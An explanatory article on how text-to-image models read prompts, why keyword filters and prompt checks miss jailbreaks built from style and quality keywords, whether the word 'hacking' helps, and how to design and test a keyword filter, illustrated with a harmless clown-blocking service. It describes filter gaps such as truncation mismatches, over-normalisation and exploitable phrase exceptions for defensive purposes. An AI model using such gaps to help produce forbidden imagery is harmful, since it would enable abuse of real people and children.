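# Style and quality keywords in image-generator jailbreaks, and why keyword filters miss them

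## How an image generator reads a prompt and where it is checked

An image generator is a program that makes a picture from a user's written description, called a prompt. Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and the image tools inside ChatGPT and Google's Gemini all work this way. Users often name a subject and then add many words about its look, as in "a lighthouse at dusk, oil painting, soft light, masterpiece, 8k". "Oil painting" and "soft light" are style modifiers, words or phrases that set the look of a picture. "Masterpiece" and "8k" are quality keywords, which people add in the hope of improving the picture overall. A long run of both in one prompt is called a keyword stack.

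Companies that run image generators forbid some kinds of picture. The simplest way to enforce this is a keyword filter, which rejects any prompt containing a word or phrase on a fixed list. Some prompts, including keyword stacks, get the forbidden picture anyway. Such prompts are called jailbreaks. Newer products are still vulnerable. According to Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* (2026), the security company White Circle reported in a September 2026 preprint that about 13% of its automated attempts on OpenAI and Google image models produced explicit pictures that the models were meant to block.

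A list of blocked words is a weak defence because of how an image generator processes words.

### From text to picture

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a freely downloadable model from 2022. When it receives a harmless prompt such as "a red bicycle against a brick wall, watercolour", software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 49,000 entries. A common word is usually one token, while a rare name or a misspelling becomes several. Each token has a number, and the rest of the system works only with numbers.

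Those numbers go into a text encoder, a neural network that turns tokens into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text or picture, and similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021 and trained on about 400 million captioned pictures. The training moved each picture's embedding closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other captions.

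"Close" has an exact sense here. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings *a* and *b*:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The upper part multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results; the lower part divides out their lengths. A value of 1 means that both point in the same direction. "Bike" and "bicycle" should score high, though they look rather different on the page, and "bicycle" and "icicle" should score lower, though they share most of their letters. (Unrelated texts often score well above 0 in CLIP, so anyone who builds a check on this measure has to find the cut-off by testing.)

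CLIP's text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens. Two mark the beginning and end of the text, which leaves 75 for the user. Commas count as tokens, so a long list of comma-separated keywords reaches the limit quickly. The unmodified software drops everything past the limit, but several popular interfaces avoid this by encoding a long prompt in pieces.

Then comes the drawing. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model: its developers trained it to estimate the noise in a noisy picture. It starts from pure random noise, removes part of what it estimates to be noise, and repeats this for a few dozen steps. The embeddings feed into every step, which is how redness and bicycles get into the result. At each step the software usually makes two estimates, one with the prompt (*e*ₚ) and one with an empty prompt (*e*₀), and exaggerates the difference between them:

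*e* = *e*₀ + *w* (*e*ₚ − *e*₀)

With *w* = 1, this is the estimate with the prompt. Common settings are around 7, which moves the picture much more strongly towards the text. The words only shift the estimate in some direction, and the generator never looks up "bicycle" in a list. A different text with nearly the same embeddings therefore shifts the estimate in nearly the same way.

### Systems with a language model in front

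Many current systems use a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, to handle the user's prompt. In some, the language model expands a request of a few words into a paragraph, which the picture model then draws. DALL·E 3 works this way inside ChatGPT, whereas DALL·E 2 relied on CLIP. In others, a language model replaces the short text encoder or generates the picture itself during a conversation. Companies publish little about their newest systems, so outsiders often have to guess which arrangement a system uses.

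The change gives a filter more to check. The 77-token limit no longer applies, so a prompt can run to hundreds of words. A request may also depend on earlier messages, as "now put it in the rain" does. Many systems accept an uploaded photograph, and the prompt may then omit the most important fact about the request, which is who is in the photograph. Where a language model rewrites the request, a check on the user's text alone misses anything the rewrite adds.

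### Three places for a check

A service that forbids pictures of clowns, for example, can put a safeguard on the prompt, in the generating model, or on the finished picture.

The prompt check comes first and takes the least compute, because the service can refuse a request before generating an image. The check may be a keyword filter or a prompt classifier, a trained model that scores how likely a prompt is to ask for forbidden content. Both examine only text, so neither can determine in advance everything the image will contain. For example, "a circus parade at night" is an innocent request that doesn't mention a clown, but the picture may include one.

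The check and the generator may also process different parts of a prompt. If "clown" appears a hundred tokens into a prompt for plain Stable Diffusion 1.5, a keyword filter rejects the prompt even though the word would not have affected the image. It is worse when a prompt classifier stops reading before the generator does, because it then passes text it has never processed. A prompt check should cover all the text that the generator uses.

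Developers can also build safeguards into the generating system itself. They can remove clowns from the training pictures, retrain the model so that it no longer draws them, or train the language model in front to refuse. These changes remain when someone downloads the model, whereas prompt and output checks are separate pieces of software that a person running it at home can delete. But a model trained without pictures of clowns may draw worse circuses, and it may still be able to assemble a clown from white faces, red noses and large shoes it learned from other pictures. Retraining also takes far longer than adding a word to a list, which takes a minute.

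The last place is the output check, which examines the finished picture before the user sees it, so the wording of the request makes no difference. It would catch the clown in the circus parade. But by then the service has already spent the computing time to generate the picture, and the check has to recognise a clown in pencil, in stained glass or forty metres away in a crowd. Some facts can't be determined from the picture at all, such as whether a woman whose face it shows exists or has agreed to appear.

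### Two kinds of error

Any of these checks can make two kinds of error. A false positive is an innocent prompt or picture that a check blocks. If the clown service's keyword filter looks for the letters "clown" anywhere in the text, it will block "a clownfish on a coral reef". A false negative is a forbidden prompt or picture that a check lets through. The same filter will pass "a circus performer with a white face, a red nose and enormous shoes".

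In a hypothetical example, 20 of 1,000 prompts ask for clowns, which the filter is meant to block. It blocks 15 of them, along with 15 of the 980 innocent prompts. Its false negative rate is 25% and its false positive rate is about 1.5%, but half of the prompts it blocks are innocent. When forbidden requests are rare, as they presumably are on most services, even a low false positive rate can mean that many of the blocked prompts are innocent.

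A false negative at the prompt check becomes a jailbreak only if the generator draws the clown and the output check misses it. If the prompt check misses a quarter of the requests, every missed request produces a clown, and the output check misses 20% of clown pictures, then 5% of the requests succeed. This figure assumes that the output check does as well on these pictures as on any others, which may not hold. Stylistic framing, which means presenting a subject as a certain kind of art, photograph or scene, changes how a filter classifies the request and can also make the picture harder for an output check to classify. The second check also adds false positives, because an innocent user now has to get past both.

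### The harms and the legal duty

Image-generation services use safeguards mainly to stop sexual images of real people, child sexual abuse imagery and graphic violence.

The best-known counts of child abuse imagery come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK body that finds and assesses such material online. The IWF's *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found* (2026) reports that its analysts found more AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026), which draws on The Guardian, gives the figure as 6,310 images, about 40% more than the 2025 total. This figure covers only still images, so it is not comparable with the 8,029 for 2025 in the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), which includes videos.

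These counts cover what analysts found and assessed. They are evidence of harm but provide little information about any particular filter, because they don't separate pictures made with a commercial service from those made with a downloaded model that has no filter.

Children also report harm directly to a UK service that helps them get intimate images of themselves taken down. In the first six months of 2026, it received 420 reports of pictures that the children believed someone had faked or manipulated, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). Some of those images may not have involved AI.

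Preventing such pictures is about to become a specific legal duty in the EU. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two bans to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, that apply from 2 December 2026. One concerns AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The other concerns child sexual abuse material, and neither ban covers graphic violence.

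Most image generators have some other purpose, but a provider still may not put one on the market if forbidden pictures are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent them reliably and to correct misuse that comes to light. The regulation's preamble gives examples of safeguards, which can be grouped by where they apply. Runtime prompt guardrails apply to the prompt, data cleaning and refusal training to the model, and output controls to the finished picture. Content classification could apply to either the prompt or the picture. Other safeguards, such as usage restrictions and abuse detection, deal with users' behaviour over time.

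Under the preamble, providers should also account for foreseeable circumvention that needs no significant technical modification, and rewording a prompt needs no technical modification. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the chance of it. A provider with only a word list would probably struggle to show that. The ban on child abuse material allows legitimate red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) only where national law provides a defence.

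Two conditions in the ban on intimate imagery, consent and realism, are hard to check automatically. Consent appears in neither the prompt nor the picture, so the European Union expects systems intended to make intimate imagery to have a reliable means of collecting and demonstrating the consent of the person depicted. As for realism, the ban excludes cartoonish or physically impossible depictions of a person's body but covers a credible likeness, even in a fanciful setting. A picture's style can therefore determine whether it is illegal, but a style modifier in the prompt is poor evidence of how the picture will look, because a user can type "painting" and get a face and body that look entirely real.

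## What stacked style and quality keywords do, and whether the word "hacking" does anything

Style modifiers and quality keywords work because developers train image generators on online pictures paired with the text people wrote about them. A word that often appears beside one kind of picture pushes the generator towards that kind. Captions on the cottage scenes of the American painter Thomas Kinkade usually include his name, so adding "Thomas Kinkade" to a prompt tends to produce a softly textured painting. Adding "Unreal Engine", the name of a program for building video games, tends to produce something like a game scene. NightCafe, which runs an image generator, gives this explanation in *VQGAN+CLIP Keyword Modifier Comparison* and adds that the keywords improve fine textures more than shapes.

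Quality keywords work the same way. Professional illustrators show their work on the website ArtStation, so text that mentions it probably accompanies polished pictures more often than casual snapshots. "8k" at most makes a picture resemble others that people have described as 8k. It doesn't add pixels, because the user or the software sets the size separately.

The effect of these keywords depends on what people wrote about the images in the training data. Oppenlaender (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Prompt Modifiers for Text-To-Image Generation*, gives the example of Zdzisław Beksiński, a Polish painter with a recognisable style who never titled his works. Early generators struggled to put a requested subject into a picture in his style, apparently because the training text rarely included descriptions of what his paintings showed. Oppenlaender therefore advises users to imagine that the picture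 already exists on the web and guess how other people would have described it.

Some style keywords barely change the picture. NightCafe compared modifiers using VQGAN+CLIP, a popular system from 2021 in which one network draws a picture, CLIP scores how well it matches the text, and the software keeps altering the picture to raise the score. NightCafe generated a skeleton astronaut, then continued from that picture 126 times, each time with a different modifier in the prompt. The names of 3D rendering programs changed it a great deal, while "futuristic", "mystical" and "dream" barely changed it. NightCafe suggests that those words may be too broad to suggest a particular look. The comparison made only one picture per word and didn't score the results, so it is more an illustration than a measurement, but it is a reason not to assume that every word in a keyword stack affects the picture.

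### Six types of modifier

Oppenlaender spent the last three months of 2021 generating 885 images with VQGAN+CLIP and following artists on Twitter who shared their prompts. He sorted the wording of their prompts into six categories, based on what the artists were trying to achieve.

| Type | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subject term | Names what to draw | "an old car in a meadow" |
| Style modifier | Sets an artistic style or medium | "oil on canvas" |
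| Image prompt | Supplies a picture as a guide to subject or style | a photograph of a harbour |
| Quality booster | Aims to improve the picture in general | "award-winning" |
| Repeating term | Strengthens a subject or style by repeating it | "space whale. a whale in space" |
| Magic term | Adds something unrelated, for a surprising result | "control the soul" |

A "quality booster" is another name for a quality keyword. These keywords overlap with style modifiers. "By Greg Rutkowski" names a living fantasy illustrator and should be a style modifier, but many people added it to prompts for any subject because the results were rich in detail.

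Oppenlaender also observes that piling on extra words can add detail and improve the picture but reduce control over the subject. He attributes the effect of repeating words to language models getting stuck in loops when they produce repeated phrases. This is less convincing, because CLIP's text encoder doesn't produce text. The repeated words may instead shift the embeddings further towards the subject.

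Users of some systems can also give a word a negative weight to keep something out of the picture. In Oppenlaender's example, a negative weight on "heart" stops the system from filling a picture about love with heart shapes. On the imaginary service that forbids clowns, a user who gives "clown" a negative weight is asking for a picture without one.

The taxonomy describes one researcher's observations of a community's habits on systems that are now old. Experiments are needed to determine whether those habits achieve their purpose.

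### What the experiments found

*Design Guidelines for Prompt Engineering Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Liu and Chilton, 2022) reports five experiments on VQGAN+CLIP, with 5,493 generated images, 51 subjects and 51 styles. Most prompts had the form "SUBJECT in the style of STYLE", and people with backgrounds in art or design judged the results.

Liu and Chilton tested whether phrasing matters when the keywords stay the same. They combined 12 subjects with 12 styles and wrote each combination in nine ways, such as "an abstract painting of love" and "love in the style of abstract art". Two annotators compared the nine pictures for each combination side by side and marked any that were clearly better or worse than the rest. The phrasings did not differ significantly (p = 0.55), so Liu and Chilton advise users to focus on subject and style words rather than the words that connect them.

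That null result is weaker than it looks. The annotators gave the same verdict on 71% of the pictures, but their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.0013. If annotators agree on which pictures get the less common verdict no more often than chance, they could easily miss a real difference between phrasings.

A second experiment kept the phrasing fixed and changed the seed, the number that determines the random starting point. This time the differences were significant (p < 0.01), although the annotators' agreement was again slight (kappa = 0.13). Liu and Chilton recommend generating three to nine pictures before judging a prompt. Testing a keyword also takes several pictures with and without it, because the seed may account for the whole difference between a single pair.

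Style words could also produce the wrong subject matter instead of the intended style. Mola is a textile art from Latin America, but it is also a kind of fish, and the pictures in "mola style" came out blue and fish-like. Action painting means dripping and splattering paint, yet "a man" in that style produced a man in action. "Dark academia", a gothic look popular on social media, returned cartoon characters with green hair, probably because of the anime series *My Hero Academia*. Concrete subjects such as "ocean" and "house" also scored better than abstract ones such as "progress", with a correlation of 0.62 between how concrete a subject was and how well it came out.

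*Dynamic Prompt Optimizing for Text-to-Image Generation*, by Mo, Zhang and colleagues, gives the clearest figures on individual keywords. The researchers added single modifiers to short Stable Diffusion prompts and scored the resulting images automatically in two ways. The aesthetic score is a model's estimate of how attractive people would find the image. The CLIP score measures how closely the image matches the short prompt, using the kind of embedding comparison described earlier.

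| Prompt | Aesthetic score | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompt alone | 5.58 | 0.28 |
| with "artstation" | 5.83 | 0.26 |
| with "digital painting" | 5.79 | 0.30 |
| with "concept art" | 5.68 | 0.30 |
| with "highly detailed" | 5.64 | 0.29 |
| with "sharp focus" | 5.60 | 0.28 |

All five keywords raised the aesthetic score. "Artstation" raised it the most and was the only one that reduced the match between picture and text. These figures therefore support Oppenlaender's trade-off only for "artstation". The differences are small, and Mo and colleagues report no margins of error.

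They also trained a language model to add modifiers to short prompts, rewarding it for attractive pictures that still matched the request. Most of its additions were short. Mo and colleagues conclude that a few modifiers can improve a picture considerably, so the twenty-word stacks that people copy from one another seem unnecessary.

None of these experiments measured whether a keyword helps a prompt get past a filter. But in pilot runs, Liu and Chilton found that a few innocuous prompts naming a social-media style returned pictures reminiscent of pornography or self-harm, so a style modifier can add content the user never mentioned.

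### When the service adds the keywords

Some image services add quality keywords to the user's prompt automatically. NovelAI, a subscription service best known for anime pictures, adds them to every prompt unless the user switches this off, according to its *Add Quality Tags Toggle*. The standard setting for its V5 models puts "very aesthetic, masterpiece, no text" at the end. The added words don't appear in the prompt box, but they count towards the maximum length.

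NovelAI trained its models on pictures labeled with short tags. NovelAI's *Tagging* lists one scale for quality, which runs from "best quality" through "normal quality" to "worst quality", and another for appearance, which includes "very aesthetic" and "very displeasing". A user of these models who types "best quality" is using a label that the developers included for that purpose. In a model trained without such labels, the same words have only the associations that the model learned from captions.

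The recommended words also change between versions of the same product. NovelAI put "masterpiece, best quality" at the start of prompts for its first models, dropped "masterpiece" for the second and third generations, and has since brought it back. Someone who copies a stack of keywords from an old forum post may well be using labels that the current model wasn't specifically trained on.

NovelAI's automatic tags affect more than quality. For some models the list includes "rating:general", which looks like an age rating, and one version adds a negative weight on "feet". The company warns that the quality setting may also bias pictures towards anime characters.

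If an image service adds quality tags to users' prompts, its filter can check each prompt before or after it adds them. A filter that runs afterward will find "masterpiece" in almost every prompt, including harmless ones, so quality keywords are useless as a warning sign. A filter that runs beforehand avoids this problem but doesn't check the added tags, which is safe only if someone has reviewed them. Logs should keep both versions so that reviewers can tell which words the user typed.

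### Whether stacks still help in 2026

The makers of several current models now advise against keyword stacks or consider them unnecessary. Black Forest Labs, the German company behind the FLUX models, tells users of FLUX 3 Image to leave out quality tags such as "masterpiece". It also says that "highly detailed" and "ultrarealistic" add little to a concrete description, and that one such phrase is enough. For a realistic photograph, the company suggests describing what a camera would record, such as visible grain or a blurred foreground. One of its examples expands a 16-word idea into a 186-word description in which each sentence specifies something about the scene.

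Google gives similar advice for its Gemini image models. In *How to prompt Gemini 2.5 Flash Image Generation for the best results*, Google tells users to describe the scene instead of listing keywords, saying that the model's main strength is processing language. Davaajav and Chinoy (2026) repeat the advice for the newer Gemini image models, which Google calls Nano Banana, and write in *The ultimate Nano Banana prompting guide* that a simple list of keywords "won't cut it".

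OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* is more flexible about form. It says that short prompts, paragraphs, instructions and lists of tags can all express the same intent, and that developers should choose whichever is easiest to maintain. But developers set quality and size outside the prompt. The quality setting has levels from "low" to "max" and controls how much visual detail the model can render, which is roughly what people hoped to get by typing "8k".

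However, Google Cloud's *Prompt and image attribute guide*, which covers the older Imagen 3 model, still recommends "4K", "HDR" and "beautiful", and illustrates them with a much-improved photograph of a corn stalk. NovelAI still adds quality tags to prompts for its newest models. *Beyond magic* (Laba, 2026) examines the style modifiers that people still add to their prompts in Midjourney version 6.

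Differences in how models are trained and built probably explain most of the change in advice, including the contradiction within Google. A model trained mostly on short web captions has learned from fragments like those in a keyword stack. Newer systems are often trained on long descriptions, and many process the prompt with a much larger language model. However, none of these companies publishes the measurements behind its advice, and a vendor's guide is partly advertising.

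Many harmless users will keep typing stacks of keywords that no longer do much, while others will follow the new advice and write paragraphs. A filter therefore has to handle both kinds of prompt, neither of which is evidence of bad intent.

### Three uses of the word "hacking"

Of the words someone might stack, "hacking" needs separate treatment because it sounds as if it could affect the system itself. That idea may come from confusing three quite different uses of the word.

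It can be a subject to draw, as in "a teenager hacking a computer in a dark bedroom, film still". This is an ordinary request for an ordinary picture. (The word isn't even always about computers. A hacking jacket is a tweed coat for riding horses.)

The word "hacking" can also name an activity, as in "prompt hacking", a loose term for writing prompts that make an AI system break its rules. Including the term in a prompt doesn't itself make the system break them.

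The remaining use of "hacking" is as a supposed command, which a user adds to a stack in the hope of switching a safeguard off. No study or vendor document discussed here describes such an effect. The word isn't among the special tags that NovelAI lists or the 126 modifiers that NightCafe tried. OpenAI, Google and Black Forest Labs don't mention it in their prompting advice, and OpenAI recommends a readable format over special syntax. The closest category in Oppenlaender's taxonomy is the magic term, which is meant to make pictures less predictable and has nothing to do with filters. However, none of these sources tested the word and found that it did nothing, so the claim lacks evidence but hasn't been refuted.

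The way image generators work gives some reason to doubt that "hacking" helps a prompt get past safeguards. In a diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, the word shifts the picture towards images that people have captioned with it, just as "bicycle" would. The likely result is a laptop, green text on a black screen or a figure in a hood. The model has no list of commands that the word could match, and an output check is a separate program that the prompt can't control. The closest available evidence is Liu and Chilton's fish and running men, where a word that the user meant in one way also appeared as content in the picture.

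Adding "hacking" to a prompt is even less likely to work against a keyword filter. If the filter blocks every prompt that contains "clown", it will block the prompt with or without "hacking". The extra word can only add another reason to block the prompt, if "hacking" is also on the list.

Systems with a language model in front are harder to predict. The model processes the whole request, and its developers have usually trained it to refuse some requests based on their apparent purpose. Davaajav and Chinoy describe the Nano Banana models as reasoning about a prompt before they generate an image. Given "a lighthouse at dusk, oil painting, hacking", a language model might ignore the last word, put a laptop in the lighthouse, or take the word as a sign of bad intent, which would make a refusal more likely. A prompt classifier's score could also rise or fall slightly, as it could with almost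 any added word.

Individual success stories can't show whether adding "hacking" to a prompt helps. Suppose a service blocks a borderline but innocent prompt half the time. A user who gets a refusal, adds "hacking" and tries again will succeed half the time even if the word does nothing. People who succeed are also more likely to post about it than people who fail.

### A test that would settle it

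The operator of a service can run a controlled experiment to test whether "hacking" has any effect there. On the clown service, the operator would start with a large set of harmless prompts, run each one with and without "hacking", and compare the block rates, meaning the share of prompts the service refuses in each condition.

The prompts should be close enough to the forbidden subject to cause some false positives, such as circus posters, face-painting stalls and clownfish. Landscapes would hardly ever be blocked, so there would be nothing for the word to change. Every prompt needs a fresh session so that earlier messages can't affect the response. The operator should run the two versions in random order during the same period, in case someone updates the system halfway through.

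How many prompts this takes depends on the size of the change that the operator wants to detect. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two block rates, the usual approximation for the number of prompts in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the word has no effect. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. For a fall from 10% to 7%, the formula gives about 1,350 prompts per group. A fall from 10% to 9% would take about 13,500, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed.

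This formula treats the two groups as unrelated. Since each prompt appears in both, the operator can often use fewer prompts with McNemar's test, which looks only at prompts whose outcome changed. If adding "hacking" switched 4% of all prompts from blocked to passed and 1% from passed to blocked, the block rate would again fall from 10% to 7%, but about 430 pairs would be enough. The operator can't know those percentages beforehand, so planning for 1,350 prompts is safer. Running 135 prompts ten times each would not provide the same evidence, because repeated runs of one prompt tend to give similar results.

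A third version of each prompt, with a neutral word such as "gardening" in place of "hacking", is well worth the extra tests. If "gardening" changes the block rate as much as "hacking" does, the system is reacting to an extra word and not to its meaning. Recording which check blocked each request also helps. More refusals by the language model would suggest that it treats the word as a statement of intent, while more blocked pictures would suggest that the word has changed what the generator draws.

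If both groups of 1,350 come out near 10%, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.3 percentage points either way, so the operator can rule out a large effect on harmless prompts but not a small one. The effect might still be different for forbidden requests. The clown service can easily check that by repeating the experiment with requests for clowns on a private copy of the system, but the check is much harder for a service whose forbidden pictures would be a crime to make.

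## Building a keyword filter, and what it wrongly blocks

*Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a keyword filter as one that flags a prompt *p* if any word *w* from a list *B* is in *p*. The difficulty is deciding which words belong in *B* and what "in" means. For example, "clownfish" contains the letters of "clown" but not the word.

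Companies that run image generators rarely publish these decisions. NVIDIA has done so for Cosmos, a family of models that generate video for training robots and self-driving cars. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes a keyword filter as the first check on a prompt, followed by a language model that looks for unsafe requests in more complicated wording. A copy of the filter's code, posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face with NVIDIA's 2025 copyright notice, shows the order of the steps. NVIDIA still describes the same kind of word search on its page for a newer Cosmos model, *cosmos3-nano-reasoner*. Cosmos makes video, but the filter examines only text, so it would work the same way in front of an image generator.

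### What speaks for a list

A keyword list is fast and takes little computation. Ordinary software can look up every word of a prompt almost instantly, whereas the language models that Zhao and colleagues used to rewrite unsafe prompts added between 0.6 and 2.5 seconds per prompt. Refusals are also easy to explain, because the operator can point to the word that caused each one. If an operator adds a cartoon character's name to the list, the filter will catch every prompt with the name spelled that way, which nobody can guarantee with a trained model.

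Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, collected 6,432 prompts that ask for forbidden pictures in 14 categories, from pornography to company logos. They counted a prompt as successful if at least one of two generated pictures broke the rules. Averaged over the categories, 79% of the prompts succeeded on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with no filter. A keyword filter cut this to 11.9%, and a trained text classifier cut it to 17.0%.

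The keyword list had its largest advantage over the classifier on things that have names. For logos, the list cut the success rate from 73.7% to 2.3%, while the classifier cut it only to 62.7%. The classifier's makers had trained it to recognise sexual and otherwise unsafe text, not trademarks.

These results somewhat overstate how well the list works. Zhang and colleagues wrote it for this benchmark, because the public lists they looked at covered too few of the categories, and the prompts in this comparison named their subjects plainly. The comparison also included no harmless prompts, so a list that blocked half of all harmless prompts would have scored just as well.

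A word list helps less when no single word is the problem. Zhao and colleagues tested their system with and without its list on 412 prompts about behaviour in places such as memorials and mosques, where an activity that is fine elsewhere can be offensive. The system missed 11.2% of the 259 forbidden prompts with the list and 13.5% without it, a difference of about six prompts.

Word lists are still in commercial use. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers customers a filter for exact words and phrases. *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* suggests competitors' names as one use, which suits a list well because a company knows those names.

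### Choosing the words

The clown service will list "clown". It might also consider "harlequin", "joker" and "circus". Each would catch some clowns, but would also block other images, such as harlequin ducks or joker playing cards.

Past prompts can settle such cases, provided that someone has labelled which of them asked for clowns. The operator should count what a new word would add to the list, which may be much less than what it matches. Suppose that 2,000 past prompts contain "circus" and 100 of them asked for clowns. If 80 of those 100 also contain "clown", the filter already stops them. Adding "circus" would then catch 20 more forbidden prompts and block about 1,900 innocent ones. (These numbers are invented.)

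How broad the keyword list should be depends on whether the operator would rather block some harmless prompts or miss some harmful ones. NVIDIA's Cosmos paper describes a large, comprehensive list meant to protect users as much as possible, which means accepting some false positives. NVIDIA's page for the filter, *Cosmos 1.0 Guardrail*, describes the list more modestly, as keywords that people selected to handle corner cases. In the page's two examples, the filter allows "A dog is playing with a ball" and blocks "A man wearing only socks".

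None of the words in the second example is offensive, so the list presumably includes a phrase such as "wearing only". If so, the filter would block the man in socks as intended, but it would also block "a bride wearing only white".

Other lists contain far more everyday words. The list in Zhao and colleagues' appendix includes "baby", "teen", "knife", "recipes" and "tutorial". When a prompt matches, their system has a language model rewrite it to make it safe instead of refusing it, so someone who asks for a chef's knife still gets a picture, but it may not show a knife. A service that copied this list and rejected every match would block many ordinary requests from cooks and new parents.

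### Putting the text into a standard form

A filter normalises the prompt before looking for matches, rewriting it in a standard form so that trivial differences don't matter. NVIDIA's code first converts the text to ASCII, a set of 128 characters that covers unaccented Latin letters, digits and common punctuation. One of its later checks ignores capitalisation and repeated spaces. On the clown service, that check would treat "CLOWN" and "clown" as the same word.

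Normalising too little causes false negatives, but normalising can also destroy information. ASCII has no Russian or Arabic letters, so if a converter drops the characters it can't represent, the filter receives blank text while the generator may receive a clear request. A service that accepts prompts in other languages needs keyword lists in those languages or a different check for them.

Normalising too much causes false positives. To catch people typing "c l o w n", an operator might remove all spaces before searching. The filter would then block "a courthouse in historic Lowndes County", because the end of "historic" and the start of "Lowndes" spell "clown".

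The next step reduces words to their base forms, so that one entry covers several versions of a word. NVIDIA uses WordNetLemmatizer, which looks words up in a database of English and turns "clowns" into "clown". It works better if the code specifies whether a word is a noun or a verb. NVIDIA's code doesn't, so the tool treats every word as a noun, removing plural endings but leaving verbs such as "clowned" unchanged. Anyone who builds a filter this way should either supply the part of speech or add the verb forms to the list.

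Reduction can also merge words that mean different things. For example, "glasses", meaning eyewear, may become "glass", the material. Cosmos checks the prompt before and after reduction and blocks it if either version matches. This catches more forbidden prompts, but it also gives innocent prompts two chances to match by accident.

### Matching words and phrases

A filter can match a blocklist entry anywhere in the text, including inside longer words, or only as a whole word. PromptGate's *Keyword Blocklist*, the documentation for a small prompt-screening product, describes the first method. The table shows how three methods would handle prompts on the clown service if "clown" were the only entry.

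| Prompt | Should it pass? | Letters anywhere | Whole word | Whole word, with base forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a clown juggling oranges" | No | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| "three clowns in a tiny car" | No | Blocked | Passed | Blocked |
| "a clownfish on a reef" | Yes | Blocked | Passed | Passed |
| "a clown fish on a reef" | Yes | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| "an empty circus tent, no clowns" | Arguable | Blocked | Passed | Blocked |

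Whole words with base forms do best here, but they still fail on a fish that somebody has spelled as two words.

The empty tent is a harder case than it looks. The user plainly doesn't want a clown, so a refusal seems absurd. But image generators are bad at negation. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a prompt stating that naked running is forbidden, which may still produce a naked runner. The clown service may therefore have a reason to stop the prompt even though the user has done nothing wrong. (The filter shouldn't apply the same list to words that the user has given a negative weight.)

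Cosmos also looks for near matches. For entries of at least four characters on one of its lists, the code compares the entry with each word in the prompt, or with each run of words if the entry is a phrase. The similarity of two pieces of text is

*s* = 2*M* / *T*

where *M* is the number of characters that match in the same order and *T* is the total number of characters in both. With the standard settings, the filter blocks the prompt if *s* is at least (*n* − 0.5) / *n*, where *n* is the length of the entry.

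For "clown", *n* is 5 and the threshold is 0.9. "Clown" and "clowns" have eleven letters in total and share five, so their similarity is 2 × 5/11, or about 0.91, and the filter blocks "clowns". "Crown" shares four letters with "clown" out of a total of ten, so its similarity is 2 × 4/10, or 0.8, and it passes. If the operator raised the allowed difference from half a character to a whole one, the threshold would drop to 0.8 and the filter would block "crown" too.

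Near matching is more likely to block harmless words when the listed word is short. If "bomb" were on this list, its threshold would be 0.875, and "bombe", a dome-shaped ice-cream dessert, would be blocked with a score of 0.89. Near matching also takes more computation than looking words up. Checking a 100-word prompt against a 1,000-word list requires about 100,000 comparisons, so it makes sense to keep this list short.

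### Allowing exceptions

Exceptions fix some of these errors. NVIDIA keeps a list of allowed words for when its looser matching catches something harmless. The code first replaces each match with a marker, then restores any word on the allowed list, and blocks the prompt if a marker remains. An exception therefore cancels only its own match. On the clown service, "a clown holding a clownfish" should still be blocked even if "clownfish" is allowed.

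NVIDIA's exceptions have two limits. The code compares them with one word at a time, so an exception for the two-word "clown fish" would need extra programming. The exceptions also don't apply to the last list the filter checks, so any match there blocks the prompt.

Phrase exceptions can let forbidden requests through. If the clown service allows "clown fish" and strips commas before checking for that phrase, then "a clown, fish eye lens, film still" contains it, and the filter would pass a request for a clown. Checking exceptions before removing punctuation avoids this.

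An operator can find missing exceptions by running the list on text that should pass. A Mozilla.ai tutorial, *azure blocklist slang filter*, builds a list of recent teenage slang and tests it on *Anne of Green Gables*, a 1908 novel in which it should find nothing. This test can quickly catch an obvious mistake, but a novel shares few phrases with image prompts, so the operator would learn more from several thousand innocent prompts typed by the service's own users.

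### What to tell the user

When the Cosmos filter finds a whole-word or near match, it returns a message that names the entry. This helps developers and innocent users see the problem and rephrase, but it also lets anyone discover the list one refusal at a time. PromptGate also names the entry, although according to its documentation, the message is a leak if the list is sensitive.

A vague refusal keeps the blocked words secret but confuses people who did nothing wrong. If the service rejects a request for a clownfish without explanation, the user may conclude that it forbids fish. A reasonable compromise is to name the rule ("this service doesn't make pictures of clowns"), keep the matched word in the logs, and let users report mistakes. Hiding the word "clown" is pointless anyway, since anyone who has read the rules can guess that it is on the list.

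The message should also depend on whose words caused the match. According to NVIDIA's *Cosmos Guardrail*, Cosmos checks both the user's prompt and the longer version that a language model writes from it. NVIDIA separately tests whether the expansion adds unsafe details. If the user types "a circus parade at night" and the filter matches "clown", which the language model added, the user shouldn't get a warning. The service can discard the expansion and write another.

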